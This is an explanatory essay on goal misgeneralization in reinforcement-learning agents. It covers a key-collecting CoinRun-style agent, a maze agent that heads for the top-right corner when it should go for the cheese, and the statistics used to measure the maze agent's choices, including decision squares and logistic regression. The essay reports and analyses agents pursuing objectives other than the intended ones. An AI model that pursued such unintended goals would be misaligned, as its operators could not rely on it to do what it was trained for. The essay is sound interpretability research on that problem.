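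In the test levels, the agent routinely made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. These detours delayed the remaining chests, which lowered the agent's discounted return. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have stopped collecting them once it had enough.

The edit shows that the agent's attraction to keys depends too little, or not at all, on how many chests are left. Keys were scarce in training and every key could open a chest, so picking up every key and picking up only the needed keys led to the same moves. Collecting keys was also often rewarded indirectly, because the agent could not open any chest without one.

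Koch and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They count an agent as having an objective if attributing one to it helps predict what it does, whether or not the network represents the objective anywhere. Key collecting meets this standard, but it could also be a habit, a response to the sight of a key that training never gave the agent a reason to suppress.

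One observation favours the habit. The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent already holds, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the level trying to reach these pictures. An agent trying to hold as many keys as possible would gain nothing by going after keys it already had. But the agent could have had that goal and mistaken the pictures for real keys, so the observation isn't conclusive.

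Further edits could distinguish an agent that values keys from one that collects them out of habit. The experimenter could put a spare key behind a long detour, and lengthen the detour from level to level. An agent that values keys should give up at some distance, and should accept a longer detour for three keys than for one. If the agent goes after any key in view, regardless of the distance or the number of keys, habit is the better description. Blocking the usual route to a key would also help, because an agent with a goal should look for another way round. The results would still be a matter of degree, and an agent could easily act as if it values keys over short distances and out of habit over long ones.

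### Probing a hidden policy or just watching it

These experiments assume that intervening is worth the effort. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) measured how much intervention adds when the investigator is a large language model. The model had to write programs that acted like 75 existing game-playing programs, whose code was hidden. The programs came from five games, including poker and a multiplayer version of Snake.

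In each of five rounds, the model received records of 20 games between the hidden program and various opponents. In the passive condition, it had only these records. In the active condition, it could also write up to five opponents designed to draw out informative behaviour. Unlike a researcher with a level editor, it could not place the hidden program directly in chosen situations. The score was the average distance between the two programs' actions in the same situations, from 0 for identical actions to 1 for completely different or invalid ones. Programs picked at random from the available pool scored 0.35.

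Rahmani and colleagues compared the two conditions for four models. These are the average distances across the five games, so lower is better:

| Model | Watching only | Watching and probing |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much. The researchers count 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game where probing helped, but their table of averages has five where it did worse. The gains may come partly from the extra games that the probes gave the models to study, and not only from better-chosen evidence.

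Some models designed poor experiments. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing, and some models frequently wrote code that failed to run. GPT-5, by contrast, wrote an opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares so that games would last longer and put the hidden program in more varied situations.

Level edits may still be necessary despite the small gains. Watching was already informative in *RevengeBench* because the hidden program had to respond to many different opponents. Ordinary CoinRun levels lack this variety because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end always appear together. The scoring also favoured the passive condition because it used games against opponents from the same pool. A model would therefore get little credit for discovering how the program behaved in a rare situation, even though that situation may be the only one that matters for inferring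 a goal.

The hidden programs were also easier to reconstruct than a neural network would be. Language models had written them, mostly in a few hundred lines or fewer, and they followed fixed rules. In the Snake game, for instance, GPT-5 inferred that its target program ruled out unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and broke ties by moving vertically. The 5×5 maze agent gives probabilities for its moves, and there may be no short program that reproduces them. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that, even for the hidden programs, different code can produce nearly identical behaviour in a limited number of games. A reconstruction could therefore predict almost every move and still get the reasons wrong.

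## The decision square and how a choice is measured

The 5×5 maze agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and not in others. To look for a pattern, an experimenter must first find the mazes where the agent has a choice and decide what counts as choosing the cheese. Mini and colleagues use decision squares to find these mazes. They use three measures of choice in different experiments, and these can give different results for the same mouse.

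### Finding the decision square

Because Procgen mazes have no loops, any route-finding program will return the same shortest paths from the mouse's starting square to the cheese and to the corner. The decision square follows from them in three steps:

1. List the squares on the path to the cheese, in order from the start, and do the same for the path to the corner.
2. Compare the two lists square by square until they differ.
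3. The last square they have in common is the decision square. If one list runs out before they differ, the maze has none.

Here are two invented 5×5 levels with identical walls. M is the mouse, C the cheese, T the top-right corner, D the decision square and # a wall.

```
Level A            Level B

. . . . T          . . C . T
# # . # #          # # . # #
. . D . .          . . . . .
. # # # .          . # # # .
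M # . . C          M # . . .
```

In Level A, both paths go up two squares and right two squares to D. From there, the path to the corner goes up and the path to the cheese goes right. In Level B, the cheese is on the way to the corner, so the paths never divide.

The path distances are enough to find the square without comparing lists. If d stands for path distance, the number of steps that the two paths share is

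[d(start, cheese) + d(start, corner) − d(cheese, corner)] / 2.

In Level A this is (8 + 8 − 8)/2 = 4 steps, which leads to D. In Level B it is (6 + 8 − 2)/2 = 6 steps, the whole path to the cheese.

### From 10,000 levels to 5,239

A mouse in Level B that was after the corner and nothing else would run into the cheese on its way, which would end the level and count as a success. A mouse that was after the cheese would make the same six moves. Such levels would raise the agent's success rate without providing any evidence about its preference. (The paths also fail to divide if the corner comes first and the cheese lies beyond it, although a mouse that stopped in the corner there would reveal something.)

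CoinRun has the same problem because the agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, and the researchers had to estimate how often this happens. In a maze, they can identify the uninformative levels from the layout and exclude them. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in their test with a yellow gem and a red line. Their figure of 89% preference for the gem excludes cases in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem.

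For the behavioural statistics, Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 different random seeds between 0 and 1,000,000 and ran the policy once in each maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, which left 5,239 rollouts. They made the second exclusion because they wanted to test behaviour outside the training conditions, and because cheese in that region would probably be only a few steps from the decision square anyway.

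In an earlier account of the same analysis, the forum post *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) do not mention the second exclusion. They also start with 10,000 rollouts and end with 5,239, but say only that they screened for levels with a decision square. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a second exclusion should have left fewer levels. Cheese in the top-right region can still be off the path to the corner, and the post shows a maze with both the cheese and the decision square in that region.

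If the researchers did apply the second exclusion, the results don't cover mazes of 5×5 or smaller, because the top-right 5×5 squares fill the whole of such a maze. Level A would be excluded even though it has a decision square. The results also wouldn't cover the levels with the cheese closest to the corner.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 rollouts. This success rate is for mazes where the two paths divide, not for ordinary Procgen mazes, which include many levels like Level B.

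### Three ways to score a choice

The simplest measure is whether the mouse reached the cheese in one sampled rollout. This covers the whole run, including anything that goes wrong after the decision square, but it is noisy for any single maze. If the agent would reach the cheese in 60% of runs, one rollout shows only a success or a failure. This noise averages out over thousands of mazes, but errors that depend on the layout don't.

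The first-move probability requires no sampling. The experimenter puts the mouse on the decision square, runs the network once, and reads off the probability of the first move towards the cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded this probability and the probability of the first move towards the corner in 100 mazes.

They need both numbers because the mouse can also stay put, or go back the way it came. Suppose that it steps towards the cheese with probability 0.45, steps towards the corner with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays where it is. A first-move probability of 0.45 looks like indifference. But the agent has no memory, and staying put leaves the image unchanged, so the same probabilities apply at the next step, and the next. When the mouse finally leaves the square, it goes towards the cheese in

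0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

of cases.

The network's outputs are also unevenly divided among the directions. According to Turner and colleagues, three of the fifteen outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and seven leave it where it is. A network that gave every output the same probability would therefore go right three times as often as up, which in Level A would look like a preference for the cheese. Training can correct the imbalance, and it may matter little in this agent, but an experimenter with only a few mazes should make sure that the cheese isn't always in the same direction from the decision square.

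The third measure, the normalised path probability, covers a whole path and can be calculated for any target square, whether or not there is cheese on it. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₜ be the squares on the shortest path from the start to the target, and let π(aᵢ | sᵢ) be the probability of taking the correct action aᵢ on square sᵢ. The measure is

P_path = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

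The product inside the brackets is the probability of reaching the target without a wrong or wasted step. Taking the t-th root gives the geometric mean, the typical probability of a correct step. If the target is the starting square, the measure is the probability of staying there.

Mini and colleagues use this measure to colour each square of a maze by how readily the mouse goes there. Squares near the path from the bottom left to the top right score higher than squares far from it.

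### Why longer paths can look like weaker preferences

Suppose that a mouse has already decided to go for the cheese and takes each step correctly with probability 0.98. Its chance of walking straight to cheese 10 steps away is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%,

and for cheese 40 steps away it is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%.

The mouse pursues the cheese equally strongly in both mazes, but an experimenter who recorded only whether it reached the cheese could conclude that it pursues distant cheese less strongly.

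The next table compares the three measures in this case and in a second one, where the mouse is unlikely to turn towards the cheese. There, the first step from the decision square has probability 0.05 and every later step has probability 0.99. Both paths are counted from the decision square.

| Measure | 10 steps, each 0.98 | 40 steps, each 0.98 | 10 steps, reluctant at first | 40 steps, reluctant at first |
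|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of walking straight to the cheese | 82% | 45% | 5% | 3% |
| First-move probability | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Normalised path probability | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Only the first-move probability is unaffected by path length both when all steps are equally likely and when the mouse is unlikely to take one of them. The normalised path probability removes the effect in the first case, but in the second it averages the unlikely step with all the likely ones, so the decision counts for less on longer paths. A mouse that would walk straight to the cheese in only 3% of attempts can score 0.92. The normalised path probability is therefore better for comparing how readily the mouse goes to different parts of a maze than for measuring a choice at one square.

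The published regression predicts the agent's choice from distances. It measured that choice by whether the mouse reached the cheese in the sampled rollout, which is the measure most exposed to this problem. Grietzer and Turner acknowledge the problem in a footnote. When they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese, they looked at the first-move probability instead, because a shorter path needs fewer correct random outcomes in a row. The edits therefore provide evidence about path distance that avoids this weakness in the regression.

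The 82% and 45% probably exaggerate the problem, because they are calculated as if a single slip kept the mouse from ever reaching the cheese. A mouse that takes one step back in a corridor can step forward again, with the same probabilities as before. A longer path lowers the chance of ever reaching the cheese only if a slip can take the mouse to a place where the policy leads it away from the cheese, such as a side branch or the decision square itself. How often this happens depends on the policy. If each step were correct with probability 0.999, even the calculation that allows no slips would give 99% for 10 steps and 96% for 40. Grietzer and Turner do not estimate how much of the measured effect of path distance slips could explain.

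They also suspect that logits, the network's raw scores for each action before conversion to probabilities, would have shown the effect of Euclidean distance more clearly than the rate of reaching the cheese did. When a probability is close to 1, a large change in the odds changes it very little. An increase from 0.98 to 0.998, for example, raises the odds from 49:1 to 499:1, but would barely show in a yes-or-no outcome. They did not run the statistics on logits because collecting them would have taken substantial extra work.

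### Arrows on every square

Mini and colleagues' arrow maps, which they call vector fields, cover the whole maze instead of one square or one path. The arrow on each square has the components

x = π(right) − π(left)

y = π(up) − π(down).

If the mouse goes right with probability 0.6, left with 0.1 and up with 0.2, and stays put with 0.1, the arrow extends 0.5 units right and 0.2 up. A long arrow means the policy strongly favours one direction, and a chain of long arrows shows the route the mouse will usually take.

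Short arrows are harder to interpret because the subtraction discards information. Suppose the path to the cheese goes left from the decision square and the path to the corner goes right. There is no arrow if the mouse takes each path with probability 0.5, but there is also no arrow if it never moves from the square. Interpreting a very short arrow therefore requires checking the separate probabilities.

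The maps can show a change of direction that measurements at the decision square would miss. In one of Mini and colleagues' mazes, the arrows lead to the cheese from the squares near it, but from elsewhere they follow a path towards the top right. If the mouse passes the turning to the cheese in such a maze, a low first-move probability correctly reflects that choice, but doesn't show that the same mouse would have gone for the cheese from a few squares further in. Grietzer and Turner point out that decision-square data alone can't show whether the agent has the same goal at every step, since that requires looking at more than one step in the same maze.

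The published maps are not a fair sample, though. Turner and colleagues chose the mazes in their forum post for being interesting and small enough to read. They warn in a footnote that this selection gives a somewhat slanted view, because the network goes to the cheese in many test mazes and they wanted examples of it competently pursuing each target. The maps can suggest what might influence the mouse, but estimating how often it goes to the cheese requires randomly drawn levels.

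### Mazes where the mouse reaches neither target

Mini and colleagues recorded only whether the mouse reached the cheese. In about 1,500 of the 5,239 rollouts it did not, but these were not all choices of the corner, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither. The regression therefore does not quite match their introduction of it as a prediction of whether the policy goes to the cheese or to the place where the cheese used to be.

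Seed 0 is one of these mazes. The mouse doesn't take the cheese and heads for the right-hand side, but it settles well short of the corner. Turner and colleagues had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, so they at first dismissed mazes like this one as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals are richer than a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top-right region". They still think the agent has some kind of top-right goal, since it often goes there, especially when no cheese is nearby.

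The two-way description still appears in a reader's comment on *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a later analysis of the same network. The comment describes parts of the network as pushing for one move or the other, with the mouse going to the cheese if the push towards it is stronger and to the corner otherwise. This describes the first step from the decision square reasonably well, but it doesn't account for runs that end somewhere other than the cheese or the corner.

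The branch that leads to the corner usually leads to many other squares too, so a mouse whose first step is into that branch may be heading for any of them. In seed 0, the first-move probability can show that the mouse turns away from the cheese, but not that it is pursuing the corner.

Stopping short doesn't establish a third goal either. The mouse might be attracted to something near where it stops, or it might be trying and failing to reach the corner. Unlike the CoinRun tests, the maze regression doesn't count getting stuck separately. If the mouse gets stuck more often in large mazes, where the cheese also tends to be further away, its failures would make distant cheese look less attractive than it is.

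Recording the square where each rollout ends would separate the three outcomes. The experimenter could then check whether runs that end at neither target stop in similar places, and edit the walls around those places to see whether the mouse still stops there.

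## Predicting the maze agent's choice from distances

Mini and colleagues analysed the 5,239 rollouts to find out whether anything about a maze predicts if the mouse will reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no result. The candidate predictors came from Turner and colleagues, who had the impression from watching videos of the agent that three distances mattered: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner.

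### Logistic regression and the L1 penalty

Logistic regression combines the features of a maze into a score,

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

and converts the score into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each x is a feature, such as a distance, and each b is a coefficient the method estimates from the data. The intercept, b₀, is the score when every feature is zero. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, a large positive score means a probability near 100%, and a large negative score means one near 0%. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding one unit to a feature multiplies the odds of reaching the cheese by eᵇ, whatever the values of the other features.

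Suppose the only feature is the distance to the cheese in squares, its coefficient is −0.2, and the intercept is 2. Cheese 5 squares away gives a score of 1 and a probability of 73%. At 10 squares the probability is 50%, and at 15 squares it is 27%.

To fit the model, a program looks for the coefficients that minimise

−Σ log P(what happened) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|).

The sum on the left runs over all the mazes and is small if the model gave high probabilities to the actual outcomes. The rest is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty grows by λ for each unit a coefficient moves away from zero, so a feature that improves the fit by less than λ per unit gets a coefficient of exactly zero. An L2 penalty, which uses the squares of the coefficients, barely grows near zero and therefore tends to leave many small coefficients in the model. The documentation of scikit-learn,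 a machine-learning library, has an example that sorts images of handwritten digits into small and large numbers. There, the L1 penalty set 84% of the coefficients to zero and the L2 penalty only 5%, but the L1 model was slightly less accurate (86% compared with 89%).

The penalty depends on the units of measurement. Measuring distances in half-squares instead of squares would double every distance and halve the distance coefficients, which would halve the penalty on them. Analysts therefore usually standardise each feature first, by subtracting its average from each value and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised distance of 1 is one standard deviation longer than average.

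Mini and colleagues fitted each model on a random 80% of the mazes and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 1,048 mazes, then repeated this with new random splits. A model predicts "cheese" if it gives that outcome a probability above 50%, and its accuracy is the share of test mazes it predicts correctly.

### Eleven ways to measure closeness

"Close" could mean close in a straight line or close on foot, and the top right could mean the corner itself or the whole 5×5 region where the cheese had been in training. The researchers tried every combination. They took the Euclidean distance and the path distance for each of five pairs of landmarks:

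- the cheese and the top-right 5×5 region
- the cheese and the corner
- the cheese and the decision square
- the decision square and the top-right 5×5 region
- the decision square and the corner.

The eleventh feature is the norm of the cheese's coordinates, which is its straight-line distance from the bottom-left of the full 25×25 grid. Grietzer and Turner included it as a minimal version of closeness to the top right. The maze's top-right corner is in a different place in different levels, so the network would have to take in the layout of the whole maze to find it. But the network could use a fixed position in the image without working out where the maze ends.

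### How well each feature predicts on its own

Since the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the rollouts, a predictor that ignores the maze and always answers "cheese" is right that often, so 71.4% is the baseline. These are the accuracies of models with a single distance, averaged over 1,000 random splits:

| Distance between | Euclidean | Path |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheese and top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% | 73.5% |
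| Cheese and corner | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and corner | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The size of the cheese's coordinates scored 71.3%.

All six distances that involve the cheese predict better than the baseline and have negative coefficients, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. For each of the three pairs, the Euclidean distance predicts better than the path distance, although the mouse has to walk round the walls. The distances from the decision square to the top right do not improve the prediction on their own.

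The cheese's coordinates probably predict the agent's choice poorly because small mazes sit in the middle of the grid. In a 9×9 maze, cheese five squares to the left of the top-right corner is about 19 squares from the bottom-left of the grid. In a 25×25 maze, cheese in the top-left square is 24 squares from the bottom-left. The larger distance makes the cheese in the large maze seem closer to the top right, but it is 24 squares from its maze's top-right corner, compared with five in the small maze.

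Accuracy falls below the baseline when the model is wrong more often than right in the few mazes where it doesn't predict "cheese". The worst two features fall short by 0.6 percentage points, or about six of the 1,048 test mazes. This doesn't prove that a feature is misleading or unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the mouse reached the cheese in 63% of mazes with a distant decision square and in 80% of the others. The distance would clearly matter, but the best prediction would still be "cheese" in every maze, so the accuracy would equal the baseline. A feature affects accuracy only when it moves the predicted probability across 50%. A measure that scores the probabilities themselves, such as the sum that the fitting program minimises, would reflect the difference.

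### Three distances together

The main model uses three of the features. The researchers chose them because their coefficients kept the same sign when other features were added or removed, a test that matters because many of the distances are correlated. The fitted score is

z = 1.355 − 1.405 × (cheese to corner, Euclidean)
  − 0.577 × (decision square to cheese, path)
  − 0.516 × (decision square to cheese, Euclidean).

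Its accuracy is 82.4%, 11 percentage points above the baseline of always answering "cheese". In a test set of 1,048 mazes, that is about 115 more correct predictions, far more than chance would explain. The agent's choice is therefore related to the maze.

Neither account of the analysis gives the units of the distances, but they can't be plain squares and steps. If they were, a maze with the cheese 10 squares from the corner, and 10 steps and 7 squares from the decision square, would score about −22, which puts the mouse's chance of reaching the cheese at less than one in a billion. The model would predict failure in almost every maze and be right less than 30% of the time.

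Standardised distances fit the published numbers much better. If the distances roughly follow bell curves, the coefficients imply an average probability of about 71% over all the mazes, almost exactly the rate at which the mouse reached the cheese. On that reading, the model makes these predictions:

| Maze | Score | Chance of reaching the cheese |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three distances average | 1.355 | 79% |
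| Cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner | −0.050 | 49% |
| Path from decision square to cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.778 | 69% |
| Both distances from decision square to cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.262 | 57% |
| All three distances one standard deviation longer | −1.143 | 24% |
| All three distances one standard deviation shorter | 3.853 | 98% |

The cheese's distance from the corner has the largest effect. One extra standard deviation of this distance multiplies the odds that the mouse goes to the cheese by about 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the path distance from the decision square. Turner and colleagues compare two mazes that illustrate this. In one, the mouse makes a four-step detour for cheese well on the way to the corner. In the other, it ignores cheese that is only two steps off its route but near the start, even though this cheese is closer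 to the decision square by both distance measures.

The percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effects. Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of the coefficients are often unreliable, and put more weight on their signs and stability. They also don't publish the standard deviations, so readers can't convert "one standard deviation farther" into a number of squares.

The same three features also have some predictive value for other networks. The researchers fitted the model to 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks, including the 5×5 maze agent, with about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner was negative for every network, ranging from −1.2 to −2.3. The coefficient for path distance was also negative for every network. The researchers left out the networks trained with cheese in the top-right 1×1 and 2×2 squares because these didn't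 pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

### The errors that remain

The model is wrong in 17.6% of mazes, and its error rate is probably higher in mazes where the mouse fails to reach the cheese. Of every 1,000 mazes, the mouse fails in 286, and the model makes 176 errors. The published accuracy is consistent with the model identifying only 110 of the 286 failures, if every error was a failure it predicted as a success, or all 286, if every error was a success it predicted as a failure. If we assume bell curves again, the model would predict failure in about 22% of mazes, and would correctly predict a little under 60% of the failures and over 90% of the successes.

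Some of the errors must come from chance, because each outcome is from a single sampled rollout. If the mouse would reach the cheese in 70% of runs through a certain maze, a predictor that knew this would still be wrong 30% of the time. The noise ceiling is the average accuracy of such a perfectly informed predictor:

ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p),

where p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese in a given maze. If the ceiling were 85%, the three distances would capture nearly everything about the maze that can be predicted. If it were 98%, most of the model's errors would have some other cause.

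Mini and colleagues do not report a ceiling, but there is a rough lower limit. When Grietzer and Turner added two more features, the accuracy rose to 84.5%, so the ceiling is probably at least that high. Chance could still account for most of the errors. A second run through each of the 5,239 mazes would narrow this down. If the two runs ended differently in 10% of mazes, for example, the unavoidable error would be somewhere between 5% and 10%. (A maze with probability p gives different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never less than the smaller of p and 1 − p, and never more than twice that.)

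Missing features are another possibility. None of the eleven features records the size of the maze, the number of side branches on the way to the cheese, or the direction of the first step towards it. Distances also don't distinguish cheese ten squares to the left of the corner from cheese ten squares below it, though the network may. The features also leave out any places where the mouse tends to get stuck.

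The model could also have the right features but combine them wrongly. It assumes that each extra standard deviation of distance changes the score by the same amount, and that the effect of one distance doesn't depend on the others. The mouse might instead ignore cheese beyond a certain distance, or respond to path length only when the cheese is far from the corner. The effects seem fairly smooth to Grietzer and Turner.

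The researchers' heatmaps of the same agent offer a partial check. They cover 10,000 mazes with a decision square and show how often the mouse found the cheese at each horizontal and vertical offset from the corner. A second version groups the offsets into 5×5 patches to reduce noise. The mouse always found the cheese when it was in the patch nearest the corner, and there is a clear relationship between offset and success, which the researchers describe as non-linear.

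That doesn't by itself count against logistic regression, which also predicts a curve when one plots probability against distance. The logarithm of the odds has to follow a straight line, so the heatmaps would need to show that instead. A patch where the agent always succeeds is hard to fit to any straight line, because a probability of 1 means infinite odds. If the researchers excluded cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares from the regression, as their paper describes, this patch would not have affected it.

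The pattern in the heatmaps could also partly reflect maze size. Cheese can be near the corner in a maze of any size, but it can be far from the corner only in a large one, so the outer patches include only large mazes. The patches also differ in how much data they contain. The smallest has 35 mazes, so a success rate of 50% there would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

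A calibration plot would test the shape of the model more directly. The analyst groups the test mazes by predicted probability and plots how often the mouse reached the cheese in each group against the prediction. The model is well calibrated if the two match across the groups, for example if the mouse reached the cheese in about 75% of the mazes with predictions between 70% and 80%. If the model underestimated the probability for both very near and very distant cheese, the points would bend away from the diagonal.

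The published coefficients suggest what a calibration plot might look like. If distances follow bell curves and the model's probabilities are right, its accuracy should be about 80%, close to the actual 82.4%. The model therefore seems to be wrong about as often as its probabilities imply. But good calibration wouldn't show that it includes all the relevant features. A model that gave every maze a probability of 71.4% would be well calibrated overall without using any information about the individual maze. Only the noise ceiling would show how much the model could still improve.

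### The earlier four-feature model

Turner and colleagues had first published different figures, an accuracy of 83.3% with four features against a baseline of 69.1%. They fitted the model on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. They began with all eleven features, dropped one at a time, and kept the four whose removal noticeably lowered the accuracy. Together, these four did as well as all eleven, and adding back any of the others didn't help.

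The later model has three of the same features and is slightly less accurate, but a direct comparison of 83.3% with 82.4% is misleading because the baselines differ. A fairer comparison is the share of the baseline's errors that each model removes:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This is 46% for the four-feature model and 38% for the three-feature model. In the later data, the five-feature model with 84.5% accuracy also removes 46%. The three-feature model predicts somewhat less accurately, but its coefficients are easier to interpret.

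It is less clear why the baselines differ. The 2.3-point gap between the 69.1% and the later sample's baseline could be chance if the 69.1% covers only the 2,000 test mazes, but chance is a less likely explanation if it covers all 10,000. The gap can't be due to the later sample leaving out mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, because the mouse always reached the cheese in those mazes. Leaving them out should have lowered the later baseline, but it is the higher of the two.

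The later model leaves out the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. On its own, this distance predicted slightly worse than the baseline. In the four-feature model, its coefficient was +1.326, which would make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese the farther the decision square was from the top right. Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite and wrote that the result confused them.

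## Whether correlated distances are separate causes

A distance can help predict the mouse's choice without influencing it. It is a cause only if changing it, with the other relevant features of the maze held fixed, would change the probability that the mouse goes for the cheese. The first forum post on this agent used regression coefficients as part of its evidence for such influences. In a comment that Grietzer and Turner quote, a reader, Dan Braun, replied that coefficients are hard to interpret when the features are correlated, and that "even the sign may be misleading." He suggested plotting the correlations and checking how much the coefficients changed with different data.

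### Two distances that mostly rise and fall together

Suppose the path distance and the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese, both standardised, were identical in every maze. A model with coefficients of −0.5 and −0.5 would then make the same predictions as one with −1 and 0, or −1.5 and +0.5. The data would fix the sum of the two coefficients at −1 but not how it is split between them, so either could come out positive.

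In real mazes, a winding corridor can make the path to the cheese long even when the straight-line distance is short. But the path is never shorter than the straight line, and it is usually longer when the line is longer. The correlation between the two distances is 0.886, and only mazes that depart from this pattern help to separate their effects.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much this overlap costs. For feature j it is

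VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²),

where Rⱼ² is the share of the feature's variation that a linear regression on the other features can predict. A feature unrelated to the others has a VIF of 1. With only two features, R² is the square of their correlation, here 0.785, so

VIF = 1 / (1 − 0.785) ≈ 4.65.

Grietzer and Turner treat a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 4 as a warning sign. In the three-feature model, they report VIFs of 4.64 and 4.66 for these two distances and 1.05 for the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the corner, so nearly all the overlap is between the first two.

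A VIF of 4.65 makes the standard error of a coefficient about 2.2 times as large (the square root of 4.65) as it would be without the overlap. The 5,239 mazes therefore estimate the two distances' coefficients about as precisely as 1,130 mazes would if the distances were uncorrelated, though this equivalence is exact only for ordinary linear regression. A rough calculation that assumes standardised distances gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.1. The fitted values are −0.577 and −0.516, so chance and correlation together are unlikely to explain their negative signs.

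### The sign-flip test

The researchers also wanted to know whether the coefficients would hold when other features were added. A statistician friend suggested adding and dropping features and checking whether the accuracy or the signs of the coefficients changed. Grietzer and Turner say this procedure is not fully rigorous. They started with the six distances that each predicted better than the baseline on their own, put them all in one model, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits. The table gives the six coefficients, along with the VIFs that Mini and colleagues later published for the same features.

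| Distance | VIF | Coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheese to corner, Euclidean | 107.96 | −2.522 |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 region, Euclidean | 107.52 | +0.282 |
| Cheese to corner, path | 7.88 | +1.142 |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 region, path | 8.01 | −0.003 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 5.43 | −1.200 |
| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | 5.16 | −0.523 |

Each of these distances had a negative coefficient on its own. In the joint model, two of the coefficients became positive and one was practically zero. The researchers kept the other three distances.

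Mini and colleagues print the last coefficient as +0.523, almost certainly because a minus sign was lost. The rest of their table matches the forum post exactly, and they list this distance as one of three whose coefficients did not change sign in any of the 2,000 regressions. The coefficient is also −0.516 in the three-feature model and −0.515 in a four-feature model. A real change to +0.523 would have been the most important result in the table, so they would very likely have discussed it. *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which announced the paper, describes it as a write-up of the earlier posts, so a new experiment probably doesn't explain the difference.

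The 2,000 splits are weaker evidence than 2,000 independent samples would be, because they all reuse the same 5,239 mazes. Any two training sets share about 80% of their mazes, so the coefficients vary between splits by only about half their true standard error. Even the most extreme of 2,000 splits would usually give a coefficient within 1.7 standard errors of the average, so a coefficient two standard errors from zero would probably never change sign.

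Grietzer and Turner also fitted models to 200 random subsets of the features, which tests whether a coefficient depends on which other distances are in the model. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese never changed sign. According to the post, the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the corner had "a few sign flips", and other features had many more. Mini and colleagues, however, write that none of the three changed sign. Their subsets came from the six features in the table, while the post does not specify which features it drew from, so the two accounts may describe different runs.

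A few sign flips in this coefficient would not be surprising. The feature's VIF of 108 means that the other five features predict 99% of its variation, mainly because the cheese's distance to the corner is nearly the same as its distance to the 5×5 region around the corner. If both distances are in the model, one can take a large negative coefficient and the other a positive one. The flips therefore cast little doubt on the importance of being near the top right, but we can't tell from this regression whether the mouse responds to the corner itself or to the 5×5 region.

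Grietzer and Turner consider the subset results strong evidence that this kind of overlap, called multicollinearity, did not distort their original regressions. I agree for the features they measured, but the subsets could not include features that nobody recorded. For example, if the mouse got stuck more often in large mazes, the coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner could be negative in every subset and every split.

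### Dropping one distance at a time

The researchers next removed each distance from the three-feature model to see how much accuracy it lost.

| Distances in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, Euclidean | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, path | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, Euclidean | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, Euclidean, alone | 77.3% |

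Removing the distance to the corner lowers prediction accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Removing either one of the two distances from the decision square to the cheese lowers it by only 0.5 or 0.7 points, but removing both lowers it by 5.1, so most of what either distance contributes is also available from the other. There is good evidence that some kind of closeness between the decision square and the cheese matters for prediction, but much less evidence about which kind.

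The size of the loss from removing a distance doesn't show whether that distance influences the agent. The loss can be small for a real cause if a close substitute remains in the model, and large for a feature that merely accompanies the real cause if the real cause was not in the model.

The 0.7-point loss from dropping Euclidean distance also disappeared when Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs. This surprised them because the other patterns, such as the ranking of the features and the sign flips, were the same as before. They call this result their biggest source of doubt about Euclidean distance. Mini and colleagues mention a second dataset of 10,000 mazes too, but write only that their conclusions held.

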